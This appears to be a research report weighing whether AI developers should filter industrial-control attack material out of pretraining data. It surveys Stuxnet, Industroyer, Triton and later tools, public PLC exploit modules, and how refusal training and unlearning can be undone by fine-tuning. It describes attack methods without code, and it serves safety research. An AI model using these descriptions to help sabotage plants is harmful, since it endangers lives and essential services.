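# Industrial Control System Attack Code as a Target for Pretraining Data Filters

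## Industrial control systems, data filtering and the argument in outline

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and networks that runs a physical process such as a power grid, a refinery or a water plant. A small public literature describes how attackers have sabotaged such systems. It includes recovered code and long technical analyses of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and of the later Industroyer and Triton. Large language models learn from text collected across the internet, which probably includes this literature. A developer could remove it before training. Whether it is an unusually good target for filtering depends on how industrial equipment works, how models acquire knowledge, and who else needs the text.

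### How a control system works

NIST, the US standards institute, uses the broader term operational technology (OT) in its 2023 guide to the subject. OT covers the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles data. OT includes industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work in a plant. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs control logic and commands pumps, valves, breakers or motors. It does this in a repeating cycle called a scan. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents against real controllers, divides the scan into input, computation and output.

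An engineer might program a PLC to control the pump that fills a town's water tank, starting it when the water falls below two metres and stopping it at four. At the start of a scan, the PLC reads a water level of 1.9 metres from the sensor. Its program compares the reading with the two settings and determines that the pump should run, and the PLC sends the command to start it. The PLC then repeats the cycle. At 2.5 metres, the program leaves the pump on because its memory records that the pump is already running. At four metres, it switches the pump off. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the water level, which becomes the input to a later scan. One turn of such a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

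An operator watches the level on a screen and can change the settings from there. Plants where a fault could injure people, such as refineries and chemical plants, often also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. Designers traditionally kept this controller physically separate from all other systems, though NIST notes that some modern versions communicate with the ordinary control system.

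Someone who attacks the tank wants the pump to do the wrong thing. NIST's list of threats includes unauthorised changes to a controller's instructions and false reports to the operator, so the tank might overflow while the screen displays a normal level. The attacker needs more than a network connection to do this. Zhou and colleagues point out that a PLC may accept a command that has no effect on the process, or its own logic may overwrite the change. The same pump command may have a name on one make of controller and only a number on another. An attacker therefore has to understand the particular plant, and much of that understanding is engineering knowledge found in manuals, protocol descriptions, libraries and control programs that people wrote for legitimate industrial work.

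### Why OT is harder to defend than IT

The difficulties arise largely because OT systems are old and hard to shut down. NIST puts the usual lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, and some OT systems run for more than 20. An office can reboot a server at short notice, but a plant often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant also have to test a patch before anyone installs it, so a known flaw can stay open for a long time. Some vendors never write a patch, and antivirus software may not exist for a PLC.

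Industrial devices exchange data and commands using protocols, many of which, according to NIST, "have no authentication at any level", so a device has no built-in way to check who sent a command. This mattered less when plants ran isolated networks on proprietary hardware, but many plants have since moved to standard Ethernet and internet protocols and lost much of that isolation. An OT incident can cause an explosion, a toxic release or the loss of a town's water supply, while an IT incident usually means lost or stolen data or a delay to the business.

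Long equipment lifetimes and slow patching strengthen the case for filtering, because a published attack method can keep working for years. That makes the text more dangerous than a write-up of a browser flaw that has already been patched. The case is weaker if a controller obeys any well-formed command, since an attacker who has reached it may need only the documentation and no special exploit. Removing the documentation as well would make a model much less useful to the people who run the plant.

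### What a pretraining filter does

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, called the corpus, and so picks up grammar, programming and many facts. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how it behaves, including whether it follows instructions, how it works through a task and what it declines to do.

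A pretraining filter removes chosen documents or passages from the corpus before any of this, and the developer trains on what remains. Filtering is already routine. Developers use simple rules and trained classifiers to discard low-quality text, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes, and a safety filter adds another reason to remove text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove biology text that might be relevant to weapons. A keyword search first let through the documents with few or no suspicious terms, which were more than nine in ten. A small classifier then scored the rest by meaning, and the filter removed those above a set threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic,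 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, skipped the keyword stage in the version they finally chose and had a classifier score the whole corpus for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Setting the threshold is the hard choice, because a stricter one catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text.

Two other approaches leave the training corpus unchanged. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording can often extract it. Unlearning goes further by retraining the model to answer badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an unlearning method along with a set of test questions on knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

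Both tend to be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples) as a "wrapper" over capabilities that survive underneath, and they cite multiple studies in which several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, undid the protection. If filtering works, the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject or give it the relevant text at the time of use.

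How much that difference matters depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block answers and close accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on refusals alone. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Its developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and a user with modest resources can retrain the model to stop refusing. Gaps in the model's knowledge are among the few protections that remain after it is downloaded.

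### Why not remove all of cybersecurity?

Attackers and defenders study the same things, so the simplest filter for attack knowledge, one that removes everything about hacking, would also remove knowledge that defenders need. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI, pairs each offensive skill with a defensive one: reconnaissance of a target with monitoring one's own network and the threats to it, writing malware with writing security tools, and staying hidden with detecting an intruder. A model trained without any descriptions of intrusions would be poor at helping a hospital work out how someone got into its network.

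Experiments also show this overlap. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested tagging hazardous passages instead of deleting them. To preserve harmless knowledge, the experimenters added only ordinary Wikipedia text in the biology version. For cybersecurity, they added more than 4,000 documents from the field, because benign security knowledge is so close to hazardous knowledge that the model otherwise tends to refuse harmless questions.

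One objection to filtering is that a model ignorant of security would write less secure code. A reader raised it in response to the LessWrong forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training*, which proposed leaving out offensive security knowledge. The post's author agreed that knowledge of common vulnerabilities, and of how to avoid them, should probably stay, but replied that most of the rest is irrelevant to writing safe code because compilers and operating systems apply defences against exploitation automatically. This reply is reasonable for programmers but weaker for security staff, whose job is to understand attacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses but is still safer than relying on the protections now available after training.

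These considerations favour narrow filter targets, meaning small, well-defined bodies of text that a developer could remove instead of a whole field. Narrow removal might work if O'Brien and colleagues are right about what filtering is good for. They suspect that it suits precise knowledge, such as scientific or engineering facts, that a model learns from a small share of its documents, and that it does little against general tendencies such as toxicity. Their experiments covered only biology, so this is still a conjecture. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* warns that filtering allows the targeted suppression of information. With a narrow target, outsiders can inspect and debate a short, published description of what a developer removes, which is far easier than debating everything that a classifier labels "cyber".

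The filter would target code meant to disrupt or damage an industrial process, as well as instructions detailed enough to turn into such code. It might also remove the most detailed public analyses of past attacks. This material seems at first to be a good example of a narrow target, because the subject is specialised, there are few famous cases, and most people who ask a chatbot for programming help will never miss it.

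### Has anyone tried this?

No developer or researcher appears to have run a filter aimed at industrial attack material, or to have publicly proposed one. This is uncertain because developers disclose so little. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

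The nearest precedent is a much broader removal of security data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it said it had deliberately held back. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company had noticed that skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards. It removed both and kept general coding tasks. On an internal test of writing working exploits, the model's success rate was 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim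 was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

This is weak evidence about how an industrial filter would work, because the test concerned software such as the Linux kernel, not the systems that control pumps and breakers. The Kimi blog announcement also describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, so the removal seems to have left the original pretraining corpus unchanged.

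Research on unlearning has touched on this subject only in passing. *The WMDP Benchmark* targeted hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity and biosecurity for unlearning, but left out chemistry because its researchers were less sure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which studies how to recover unlearned knowledge, includes a question on how Stuxnet spread, alongside others about smart homes, shopping websites and hospital records.

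### The six premises

A case for this filter needs all of the following to hold.

1. Severity: a successful attack on an industrial process can kill people or cut off an essential service, so that preventing even a few such attacks would be worth a good deal.
2. Few defenders: only a small group of people needs attack material from a general-purpose model, and a developer can serve them another way, for instance through gated access, which gives a capability only to vetted users.
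3. Separability: a filter can tell attack material from engineering knowledge accurately enough to remove the one and keep the other.
4. Dependence: a large share of a model's ability to help with an industrial attack disappears when the attack material is absent from training. The model cannot simply rebuild the ability from manuals and general hacking skill.
5. Durability: restoring the ability takes real effort, whether by further training or by supplying the missing text at the time of use.
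6. Benefit above cost: the harm that the filter prevents outweighs the lost help to defenders, the damage to legitimate engineering work and the expense of building the filter.

Severity and the number of defenders are facts about industry, and the evidence for them comes from incident records, engineering and the working habits of security staff. Dependence and durability are properties of models, so establishing them requires training experiments, ideally ones that compare a model trained on the material with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Separability is partly a question about industry and partly one about models, because it depends on how industrial texts differ and how well a classifier detects the difference. Weighing the benefits of filtering against its drawbacks is a judgement that draws on all of these.

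A strong premise does not make up for a weak one. An attack on a chemical plant might kill hundreds of people, but the filter would achieve nothing if a model could work out the attack from the plant's manuals. Separability and dependence are also hard to satisfy together. A filter confined to attack code is comparatively easy to define, but it may leave most of the dangerous ability intact. Extending it to protocol descriptions and control libraries would probably remove more of that ability, but also the knowledge that makes the model useful to the engineer looking after the water tank.

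## The public record of Stuxnet, Industroyer, Triton and later attack tools

Specialised malware for industrial control systems is rare. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) lists only nine examples: Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, Industroyer, Triton, Industroyer2, Pipedream, Fuxnet and FrostyGoop. Wylie, who works for Dragos, a US company that investigates attacks on industrial systems, counts a program only if it contains functions for dealing with industrial equipment, its developers meant it to do harm, and it works. This excludes ransomware that locks the Windows computers in a factory, even if it stops production, because it has no functions for dealing with industrial equipment. It also excludes tools that security testers write to probe controllers, because they are not meant to do harm.

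Nine programs would be a small target for a filter, but the public writing about them is a much larger one. The programs also differ in how useful they would be to a second attacker. The list covers only part of the threat, because attackers have disrupted industrial sites without specialised malware.

### Stuxnet

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, the main analysis by the antivirus company Symantec, estimates that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by late September, some 60% in Iran (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). Stuxnet looked for one particular arrangement of Siemens programmable logic controllers, so on most of these computers it could spread but had nothing to sabotage. Where it found a match, it reprogrammed the controllers and hid the new code from the plant's engineers.

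The code alone did not reveal the target, which Falliere and colleagues thought was something like a gas pipeline or a power plant, probably in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German consultant on control-system security, connected it to Iran's nuclear programme. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) later compared the code with evidence about the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and found two separate attacks in it.

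Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spun uranium gas at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The rotors broke often, so Iran ran a protection system that cut a failing centrifuge off from its neighbours and released the excess gas pressure that then built up. The earlier version of Stuxnet took over this system to raise the pressure and strain the rotors. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development as early as November 2005.

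A later version of Stuxnet ran the rotors about a third too fast for fifteen minutes and, roughly a month later, slowed them almost to a standstill before bringing them back up to speed. Each time a rotor slows down or speeds up like this, it passes through certain speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

Building Stuxnet took more than programming. Falliere and colleagues estimated that the attackers needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its control hardware to test on, and five to ten core developers for about six months. Langner thought a replica of the controllers would not have been enough, and that the attackers must have tested on working centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty ones respond quite differently.

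It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. No public information shows how many controllers it infected, and Langner concedes that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He estimates that the malware set the Iranian programme back by two years. He also thinks the attackers deliberately avoided catastrophic damage. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage, so steady unexplained breakages would delay the programme about as much as destroying every machine at once, and would also demoralise its engineers.

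Very little about Stuxnet stayed secret. According to its announcement, Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere and colleagues, contained all the technical details of the malware's components and data structures, including the part that infects PLCs. At least two university websites host copies of the dossier. The malware was also easy to obtain. Langner recounts that his team downloaded a copy once rumours of an industrial target began. *To Kill a Centrifuge* then added a description, missing from the code, of the plant's piping, sensors, valves and controllers, based partly on official press photographs.

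One reason Langner gave for publishing so much was that plant owners and governments had misunderstood the attack and were relying on antivirus software, security patches and networks cut off from the internet, none of which would have stopped it.

He also expected imitators. The attack was specific to Natanz, but he considered the tactics generic and listed controller-level techniques that anyone could learn by studying Stuxnet. Most abused legitimate product features, which manufacturers seldom remove. Ordinary plants are also easier to learn about than Natanz, because power stations and chemical works buy standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, and an engineer who knows one installation knows much of the next. Four years later, Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* concluded, less alarmingly, that an attacker could copy Stuxnet's methods but could not reasonably adapt the weapon itself to another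 site.

Both accounts treat Stuxnet's code as specific to its target and its method as general, so they differ less than they appear to. If they are right, an imitator would learn more from a good explanation of Stuxnet than from its code. A filter that removed the code but kept the explanations would leave most of what worried Langner in the training data.

### Industroyer

On 17 December 2016 attackers cut the power at a transmission substation in Ukraine, and part of Kyiv went dark for an hour, according to ESET's *Industroyer* (2017). ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, published its analysis of the Industroyer malware the following June. In the full technical report, *Win32/Industroyer*, Cherepanov (2017) saw signs that the malware had caused the outage but called the link unconfirmed. One sign was that the component that started the attack contained the dates 17 and 20 December 2016.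 Dragos, which calls the malware CRASHOVERRIDE, had high confidence in the link.

Industroyer was built to operate circuit breakers. It had modules for four protocols that electrical substations use, so it could send commands in a form the equipment normally accepts. Another module erased data on the victim's computers. A separate tool tried to disable a family of Siemens protection relays, which disconnect a power line when something goes wrong on it. Dragos found no espionage functions and concluded that the malware was useful for little except causing blackouts.

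Parts of the program were tailored to one victim. Cherepanov noticed that the main backdoor, which the attackers used to issue commands, always connected through the same machine inside one organisation's network. The modules that acted on the grid were much easier to reuse elsewhere. Several read their targets from a separate settings file, and some could find suitable devices automatically. Dragos judged that attackers could reuse the malware immediately in Europe and in parts of the Middle East and Asia, and in North America after adding support for a protocol common there. To attack a different industry, they would need both a new protocol module and an understanding of another physical process.

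Industroyer was portable because it used the grid's ordinary means of control, which also left manufacturers little to patch. Most of its modules relied on knowledge of how substations work and on published protocol standards, so a narrow filter could remove every copy and every analysis of the malware and still leave much of what its developers used. However, Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested the malware without also having access to the specialised equipment.

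The outage was short, and Dragos expected that even a simultaneous attack on several sites would cause only hours or perhaps a few days of disruption. ESET thought such an attack could also cause cascading failures and damage equipment. Dragos later moved closer to ESET's view, arguing that the blackout was only a first step and that the attackers probably meant to disable the grid's protection so that physical damage could follow. Their attempt to disable the protective relays failed.

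Cherepanov's report for ESET described the malware component by component, including its behaviour, its configurable settings and some fragments of decompiled code (program code converted back into a more readable form). Dragos published a report at the same time but gave only its customers the technical details it considered sensitive. It explained that a security firm has to weigh the public's need to know against the risk of showing adversaries how defenders detect and analyse them, and that the risk was greater here because no simple fix existed.

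Dragos published when it did because ESET's report was about to appear. Its restraint probably kept little from a determined reader, who could turn to ESET's report instead. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial response team, made that easy by listing the public reports together in *CRASHOVERRIDE Malware*, along with a signature that defenders could use to detect the files. Defenders needed such a list, but it also shows how material meant for them organises the subject for everyone else.

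### Triton

In June and August 2017, attackers used Triton, which Dragos calls Trisis, against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system handles emergency shutdowns. *Triton (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, records this as the first attack on such a system. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, and the US government attributes it to a Russian state research institute.

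The Triton attackers revealed themselves by accident. The security company FireEye investigated and found that some safety controllers had entered a failed safe state, which shut down the process and led the owner to investigate, as quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017). The FBI traces the fault to bugs in the malware. The known physical effect was therefore a shutdown, not an explosion or a toxic release, and the safety system did roughly what its designers intended.

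Analysts doubt that the attackers wanted only a shutdown. Wylie, in *TRISIS Takeaways*, points out that someone who controls a safety system can stop a plant by much simpler means. He regards Triton as a tool for keeping hold of the safety controller, probably for use with an attack on the ordinary control system. A combined attack could push the process into danger after disabling the equipment that should stop it.

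Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes physical damage as harder to cause than a shutdown. Forcing a shutdown takes only some knowledge of the plant, since almost any noticeable change to the safety system will make operators stop the process and investigate. To cause physical damage, the attacker must know exactly where the process becomes dangerous without its electronic protection, and where no mechanical safeguard would take over. Dragos thought an intruder probably could not learn all of this by spying on the network alone.

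Triton was also technically narrow, working on only one controller model with a small range of software versions. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* puts the number of sites using this line of safety systems at more than 15,000, yet only one was reportedly a target. Attacking another plant with the same controllers would still be a substantial new project, because engineers configure each safety system for its own process. The victim had made the attack easier by leaving the controller's physical key in the position that permits reprogramming.

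Dragos nonetheless called the attack a blueprint for others, much as Langner had described Stuxnet. In March 2022, the FBI similarly warned that attackers could design something comparable for other manufacturers' safety systems. Schneider Electric had released a corrected version of its controller in June 2018, but vulnerable older ones were still in use almost four years later.

Dragos found Triton about a month before the public heard of it. It told its customers and the US government but made no announcement, because its policy is never to be the first to disclose an industrial threat. Dragos' *TRISIS* explains that publicity forces plant operators to deal with a wave of alarm while they are still preparing their defences, and reveals to the attackers what investigators know. Dragos admits that silence has a drawback, since other operators could learn from the incident, and it publishes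 its own account once the news is out.

FireEye and Dragos kept the malware's files to themselves, but the files became public anyway. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis has mistakenly been released on the open internet*, someone probably connected to the investigation uploaded one essential part to a public malware-scanning service in August 2017. An employee of Schneider Electric uploaded the rest on 22 December, eight days after FireEye's report, so that antivirus companies could study it. Schneider had the file removed in less than a day, but other people had already copied it and posted it elsewhere.

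Sources close to the investigation told CyberScoop that the leak had lowered the barrier for advanced hacking groups, but that a random hacker could not simply pick up Triton and use it. An attacker would still have to break into a plant and reach its safety system. The leaked files provided a way to deliver code to that system, but the attacker would have to write new code that did something harmful there.

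FireEye and Dragos publicly described Triton's purpose and behaviour at some length and withheld only the working files. Their judgement supports treating attack code as a separate and more dangerous category than descriptions of how it behaves. These companies had better information than any AI developer and have already decided what to leave out of public reports, so some of the most sensitive material was never available for a filter to remove.

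### From single-site weapons to reusable tools

In 2013 Langner predicted that attackers would stop building each industrial weapon from scratch. A few experts would design the exploits, programmers would package them as interchangeable components, and people with much less skill would assemble attacks by pointing and clicking. Industroyer's modules were a step in that direction.

Later events support part of the prediction. In April 2022 Ukrainian officials announced that they had stopped an attempt to cut power with Industroyer2. It supported only one of the original Industroyer's four protocols, and it stored the details of its targets in the program itself instead of in a separate file. Its developers had reused their earlier work, but they would have to rebuild the program for every new victim.

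Pipedream, which US agencies and security companies revealed the same month, was much closer to what Langner had in mind. Wylie's biography at Dragos calls it "the first ICS attack utility belt". Wylie explains in *Understanding ICS Malware* that in one of its components, plug-ins for particular attacks share the code that communicates with the controllers, so an attacker can add a plug-in without rewriting that code. Investigators disclosed Pipedream before anyone was known to have used it to cause damage, so its practical effect remains untested.

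FrostyGoop, which Dragos discovered in 2024, was part of an attack that cut off the heating to hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine. The malware used Modbus, an old protocol that many industrial devices support. After Dragos published its findings, people asked why FrostyGoop counted as industrial malware when other offensive Modbus research did not. Wylie's definition, which requires malicious intent, is partly a response to that question.

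That answer is more useful to an investigator than to someone building a filter. Analysts infer intent partly from the victim, the group responsible and what they find at the scene, and a file of source code shows little of this. FrostyGoop is the best evidence that a general tool can cause real hardship, but it also shows that such a tool may look like ordinary research.

Reuse has grown, but new malware has remained rare. Wylie's nine programs span about fifteen years, and two of the early ones, Havex and BlackEnergy2, served mainly for spying and for gaining a foothold in industrial networks. Few groups seem to have both wanted to build such tools and been able to. This may be because the work is hard or because easier attacks are available. The difference matters a good deal for a filter, because a filter can only make the work harder.

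### Project Basecamp and the public exploit tools

Much of the public attack code for controllers comes from security researchers. The best-known release was Project Basecamp, which the small US consultancy Digital Bond presented in January 2012. Its researchers tested PLCs and similar devices from several leading manufacturers and found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them. They published the results without first giving the manufacturers time to fix the flaws. They also released exploit modules, short programs that plug into a general attack framework and take advantage of a weakness in a particular product.

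Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, defended the release by arguing that manufacturers had known about these weaknesses for years and done little. He said plant engineers needed a demonstration simple enough to convince their managers. Critics objected that he had given attackers the same demonstration, and that plants had no quick way to protect themselves.

Both arguments rest on how slowly the industry repairs its equipment. Langner described a weakness that Stuxnet had exploited in a Siemens engineering program. Siemens at first disputed that any vulnerability existed, and a patch arrived about two years later. Such a slow response makes public pressure look necessary, but it also gives anyone with the published module two years to use it.

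The most detailed count of such material comes from FireEye. SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks* reports that in 2020 the company was tracking nearly 100 publicly available tools for exploiting or interacting with industrial equipment. About 28% of them find industrial devices on a network, and 24% exploit software flaws. The rest include programs for testing devices with malformed data, tools for radio and infrared links, and a small amount of malware and ransomware.

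FireEye counted exploit modules separately. It was tracking hundreds of them, which together covered more than 500 vulnerabilities. It labelled 71% of these vulnerabilities "potential zero-days". The term usually means flaws unknown to the manufacturer, but a FireEye manager told SecurityWeek that the company had too little information to match these flaws to entries in the standard public catalogue, so some of them may have been known, and even repaired, under another description.

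Most of the modules were for two commercial frameworks that security testers pay to use. Help Net Security's *Widely available ICS attack tools lower the barrier for attackers* (2020) notes that a third, free framework had the fewest industrial modules but may have been the most dangerous, because anyone could download it. Code behind a paywall is less likely to be in a training corpus, so the number of modules a model could have been trained on is probably well below FireEye's total. But the figures are from 2020, and researchers have had more than six years to add more modules.

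FireEye believed that public tools help attackers. People with industrial expertise write these tools, which lets attackers who lack it learn faster or skip part of the learning. Experienced groups may also use them to save money or avoid revealing a recognisable style. FireEye also pointed out that defenders can use the same tools to test their own equipment and show company executives what is at risk.

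### Four kinds of public material

The public record falls into four kinds, based on what a reader could do with it. The amounts are rough estimates, except the figures for exploit modules, which come from a count.

| Kind | Roughly how much exists | What a reader could do with it | What the reader would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative reports, such as news stories and government notices | Thousands of items | Learn who attacked what, and with what result | Any working method |
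| Technical analyses, such as those by Falliere and colleagues, Cherepanov and Langner | Dozens of substantial reports | Understand how an attack worked and imitate its design | Working code, details of a new target and a way to test |
| Original or reconstructed malware code | A few programs, some in several versions | Study, run or adapt it | Access to a plant and code suited to its process |
| Exploit modules and related tools | Hundreds of modules and nearly 100 tools in FireEye's 2020 count | Find a device or exploit a known flaw in one product | Knowledge of what the device controls and what would cause harm |

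These kinds overlap. Cherepanov's report is a technical analysis, but parts of it describe the malware's behaviour closely enough that a skilled programmer could reproduce some of it. Langner's paper combines a story about Iranian politics with an account of how controllers can give their operators false information. A filter that sorts by document would have to keep or remove each of these in full, which is one reason the choice of what to remove needs separate treatment.

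Not all existing attack code is text that a model could learn from. Security companies collected 3,280 distinct samples of Stuxnet, but these represented only three variants and were compiled programs, which a language model's text corpus would normally leave out. A compiled program becomes readable training text only after someone converts it back into source code and posts the result. Exploit modules are usually short scripts, the form a model reads most easily. They therefore probably make up most of the industrial attack code in a typical corpus, and the famous malware only a small part.

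None of the four kinds of published material gives an attacker a way into a particular plant, a description of its process or a place to rehearse. Falliere and colleagues, Cherepanov and Dragos each identified some of these as essential to the attacks they studied. If these are the main obstacles, removing published attack material from a model's training data would inconvenience attackers more than it would stop them. This argument is weaker for attacks like the one with FrostyGoop, in which a tool for a widely used protocol was enough to help cut off people's heating, and the attackers did not need to understand a process as delicate as a centrifuge's.

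## Separating attack material from ordinary engineering knowledge

Before filtering pretraining data, a developer has to define what counts as attack material. The public record of industrial attacks doesn't provide a definition, because a single report may mix history, engineering and fragments of working code, and much attack code uses the same protocols and libraries as legitimate work. The developer then has to train a classifier to find attack material in a corpus where almost everything else is harmless.

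### Three ways to define the target

A developer could define the target by origin, as text from known malware; by function, as text that would disrupt an industrial process if someone ran or followed it; or by intent, as text that someone wrote to do harm.

Origin is the easiest criterion to apply, because a developer can search for copies of named programs. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes a family of open programming models and their training data, reports a similar scan of code using an antivirus program and a published set of malware signatures, the patterns that identify known malicious files. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The developers left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms, and they didn't scan documentation, scientific papers or Wikipedia. An industrial filter built this way might catch a posted copy of Triton's code,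 but it would miss the analyses that explain how Triton worked.

A list also covers only what someone has already identified. *StarCoder* (2023), which used an earlier version of the same corpus, mentions that a scanner had marked 654 files as unsafe and warns that undetected malicious code may remain. A known program rewritten in another language may no longer match the list. Filtering code by origin can also remove too much, because malware often contains ordinary parts, such as a general library for a common protocol.

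To go beyond the list, a developer might train a classifier to separate known attack code from ordinary industrial code. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) shows how such a classifier could learn to recognize whether a machine wrote the code instead of whether the code is an attack. The study tested whether a classifier could tell machine-written code from human-written code, using scripts that language models had written to attack PLCs and human-written files from public industrial security tools and libraries. A simple classifier that looked only at short sequences of characters did so perfectly, even on types of attack that were absent from its training data.

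The classifier had learned differences between the two collections that had little to do with who wrote the code. None of the machine-written files ended with a newline character, while 95.2% of the human-written ones did, so that character alone was almost enough to separate them. The score stayed perfect after the researchers removed comments and standardised the formatting, because one collection consisted of standalone scripts and the other mostly of library code and tests. An industrial filter trained on similarly mismatched collections could pass its tests but still remove an engineer's short script for reading a tank level and keep an attack packaged as a library.

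Judging code by its function avoids some of this, since it can cover code that nobody has seen before. But the effect of a control program depends on the plant. A program that stops a pump when the water reaches four metres is safe in a five-metre tank but lets a three-metre tank overflow, and the program's text doesn't give the tank's height. An automatic check can identify which industrial library a script uses and whether it suits the controller, but Rashid and colleagues warn that their own check of this kind "establishes neither safety nor maliciousness".

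Legitimate software also does much of what attackers do. Wylie gives the example of Studio 5000, which engineers use to manage and configure Rockwell Automation's PLCs. Under Wylie's definition of industrial malware, software that can do harm in a plant but has no malicious intent behind it might be a security tester's exploit kit or an ordinary industrial program "with potential for abuse". A filter that ignores intent needs another criterion to distinguish exploit kits from ordinary programs.

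A strict functional test would also leave broken attack code in the training data. One example is COSMICENERGY, a program designed to disrupt electricity supplies. According to the security company Mandiant, quoted in The CyberWire, logic errors stopped part of the program from controlling equipment, but Mandiant believed they would be easy to correct. A model could learn almost as much from this code as from a working version.

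A filter that selects code by its function can also catch general hacking tools. IOControl is a backdoor for Linux devices that attackers deployed against more than 400 industrial and other internet-connected devices and firewalls. It can erase a device's memory, which would disrupt a plant, but the same code would work on a security camera or a games console. Wylie does not count it as industrial malware because it does not need an industrial environment to be effective. A narrow filter could apply the same test and leave IOControl to whatever policy the developer has for ordinary malware.

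Intent comes closest to what people usually mean by attack code, but it often can't be determined from the text. In 2023 Dragos found a toolkit with more than a thousand public exploits, roughly 175 of them for industrial products. Its documentation and detailed vulnerability records seemed more useful to a defender than to an attacker. It could also disguise its own files, which malware authors do to hinder analysts and software companies do to protect their code. Dragos traced the toolkit to a likely maker and investigated the organisation, but still couldn't determine the toolkit's intended use. Wylie classes it as probably not industrial malware, but says one good piece of outside evidence could reverse that judgement.

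Experts can disagree about a single file. In April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware apparently aimed at Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. Dragos found malicious intent but no working industrial capability, and estimated that making the malware effective would take months. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* describes it as a mock-up or failed proof of concept, possibly made to simulate an attack. The purpose of COSMICENERGY is also uncertain. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant thought a contractor at a Russian security company might have built it for exercises, but couldn't rule out that someone else had reused the exercise code for a real attack.

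Why someone wrote attack code also has little effect on what a model learns from it. A model trained on Project Basecamp's exploit modules would learn the same techniques if a saboteur had written them.

### Hard cases

The table applies each definition to ten kinds of document. The last column is a judgement about what a narrow filter should do.

| Document | Origin | Function | Intent | Sensible decision |
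|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source library that reads and writes PLC memory | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Protocol specification | Keep | Unclear | Keep | Keep |
| Vendor manual on disabling an interlock for maintenance | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Government advisory about malware | Unclear | Usually keep | Keep | Keep |
| MITRE ATT&CK for ICS entry | Unclear | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Detection rule | Remove | Keep | Keep | Keep |
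| News history of Stuxnet | Unclear | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Researcher's exploit module for a PLC | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Detailed technical analysis of malware | Unclear | Remove parts | Keep | Remove some passages |
| Attack code with small errors | Remove | Keep | Often unclear | Remove |

A library such as snap7, which communicates with Siemens controllers, lets a program read a tank's level or change the setting at which a pump stops. Engineers need both functions to collect data and test equipment. Attack scripts import the same library, so a classifier may learn to treat its name as a warning sign. Removing the library because it can disrupt a process would be like removing a general database library because thieves use it too.

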